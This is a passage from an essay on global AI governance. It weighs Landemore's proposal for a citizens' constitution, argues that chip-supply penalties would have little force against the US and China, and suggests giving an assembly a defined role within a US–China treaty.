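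Landemore expects a global constitution to gain force the way the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 did. No court can enforce the declaration itself, but governments and campaigners cite it, and states that ignore it do some damage to their reputations. She would also penalise those who refuse to take part, including by excluding them from joint safety research and from favourable deals on chips and computing power.

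Those penalties would work best against the countries that matter least to the AI race. An American company, Nvidia, designs most of the leading AI chips, so other countries can hardly threaten to cut off the United States' supply. China has lived with American restrictions on advanced chips since 2022. The Netherlands and Taiwan have some leverage, because the most advanced chips require Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, but both depend on the United States for their security. The declaration's moral influence also took decades to build, as Landemore herself says, while Amodei was warning about the next six to twelve months.

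An assembly would have a better chance if it had a defined job in an agreement that Washington and Beijing already wanted. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies set limits in advance for officials to follow in an emergency, and later review whether those officials acted legitimately. A treaty could leave inspections to specialists, ask an assembly every two years how much risk was acceptable, and require both governments to respond publicly before changing the pace. That would give people in Peru more influence than they have now, but only if Washington and Beijing first agreed to the treaty.
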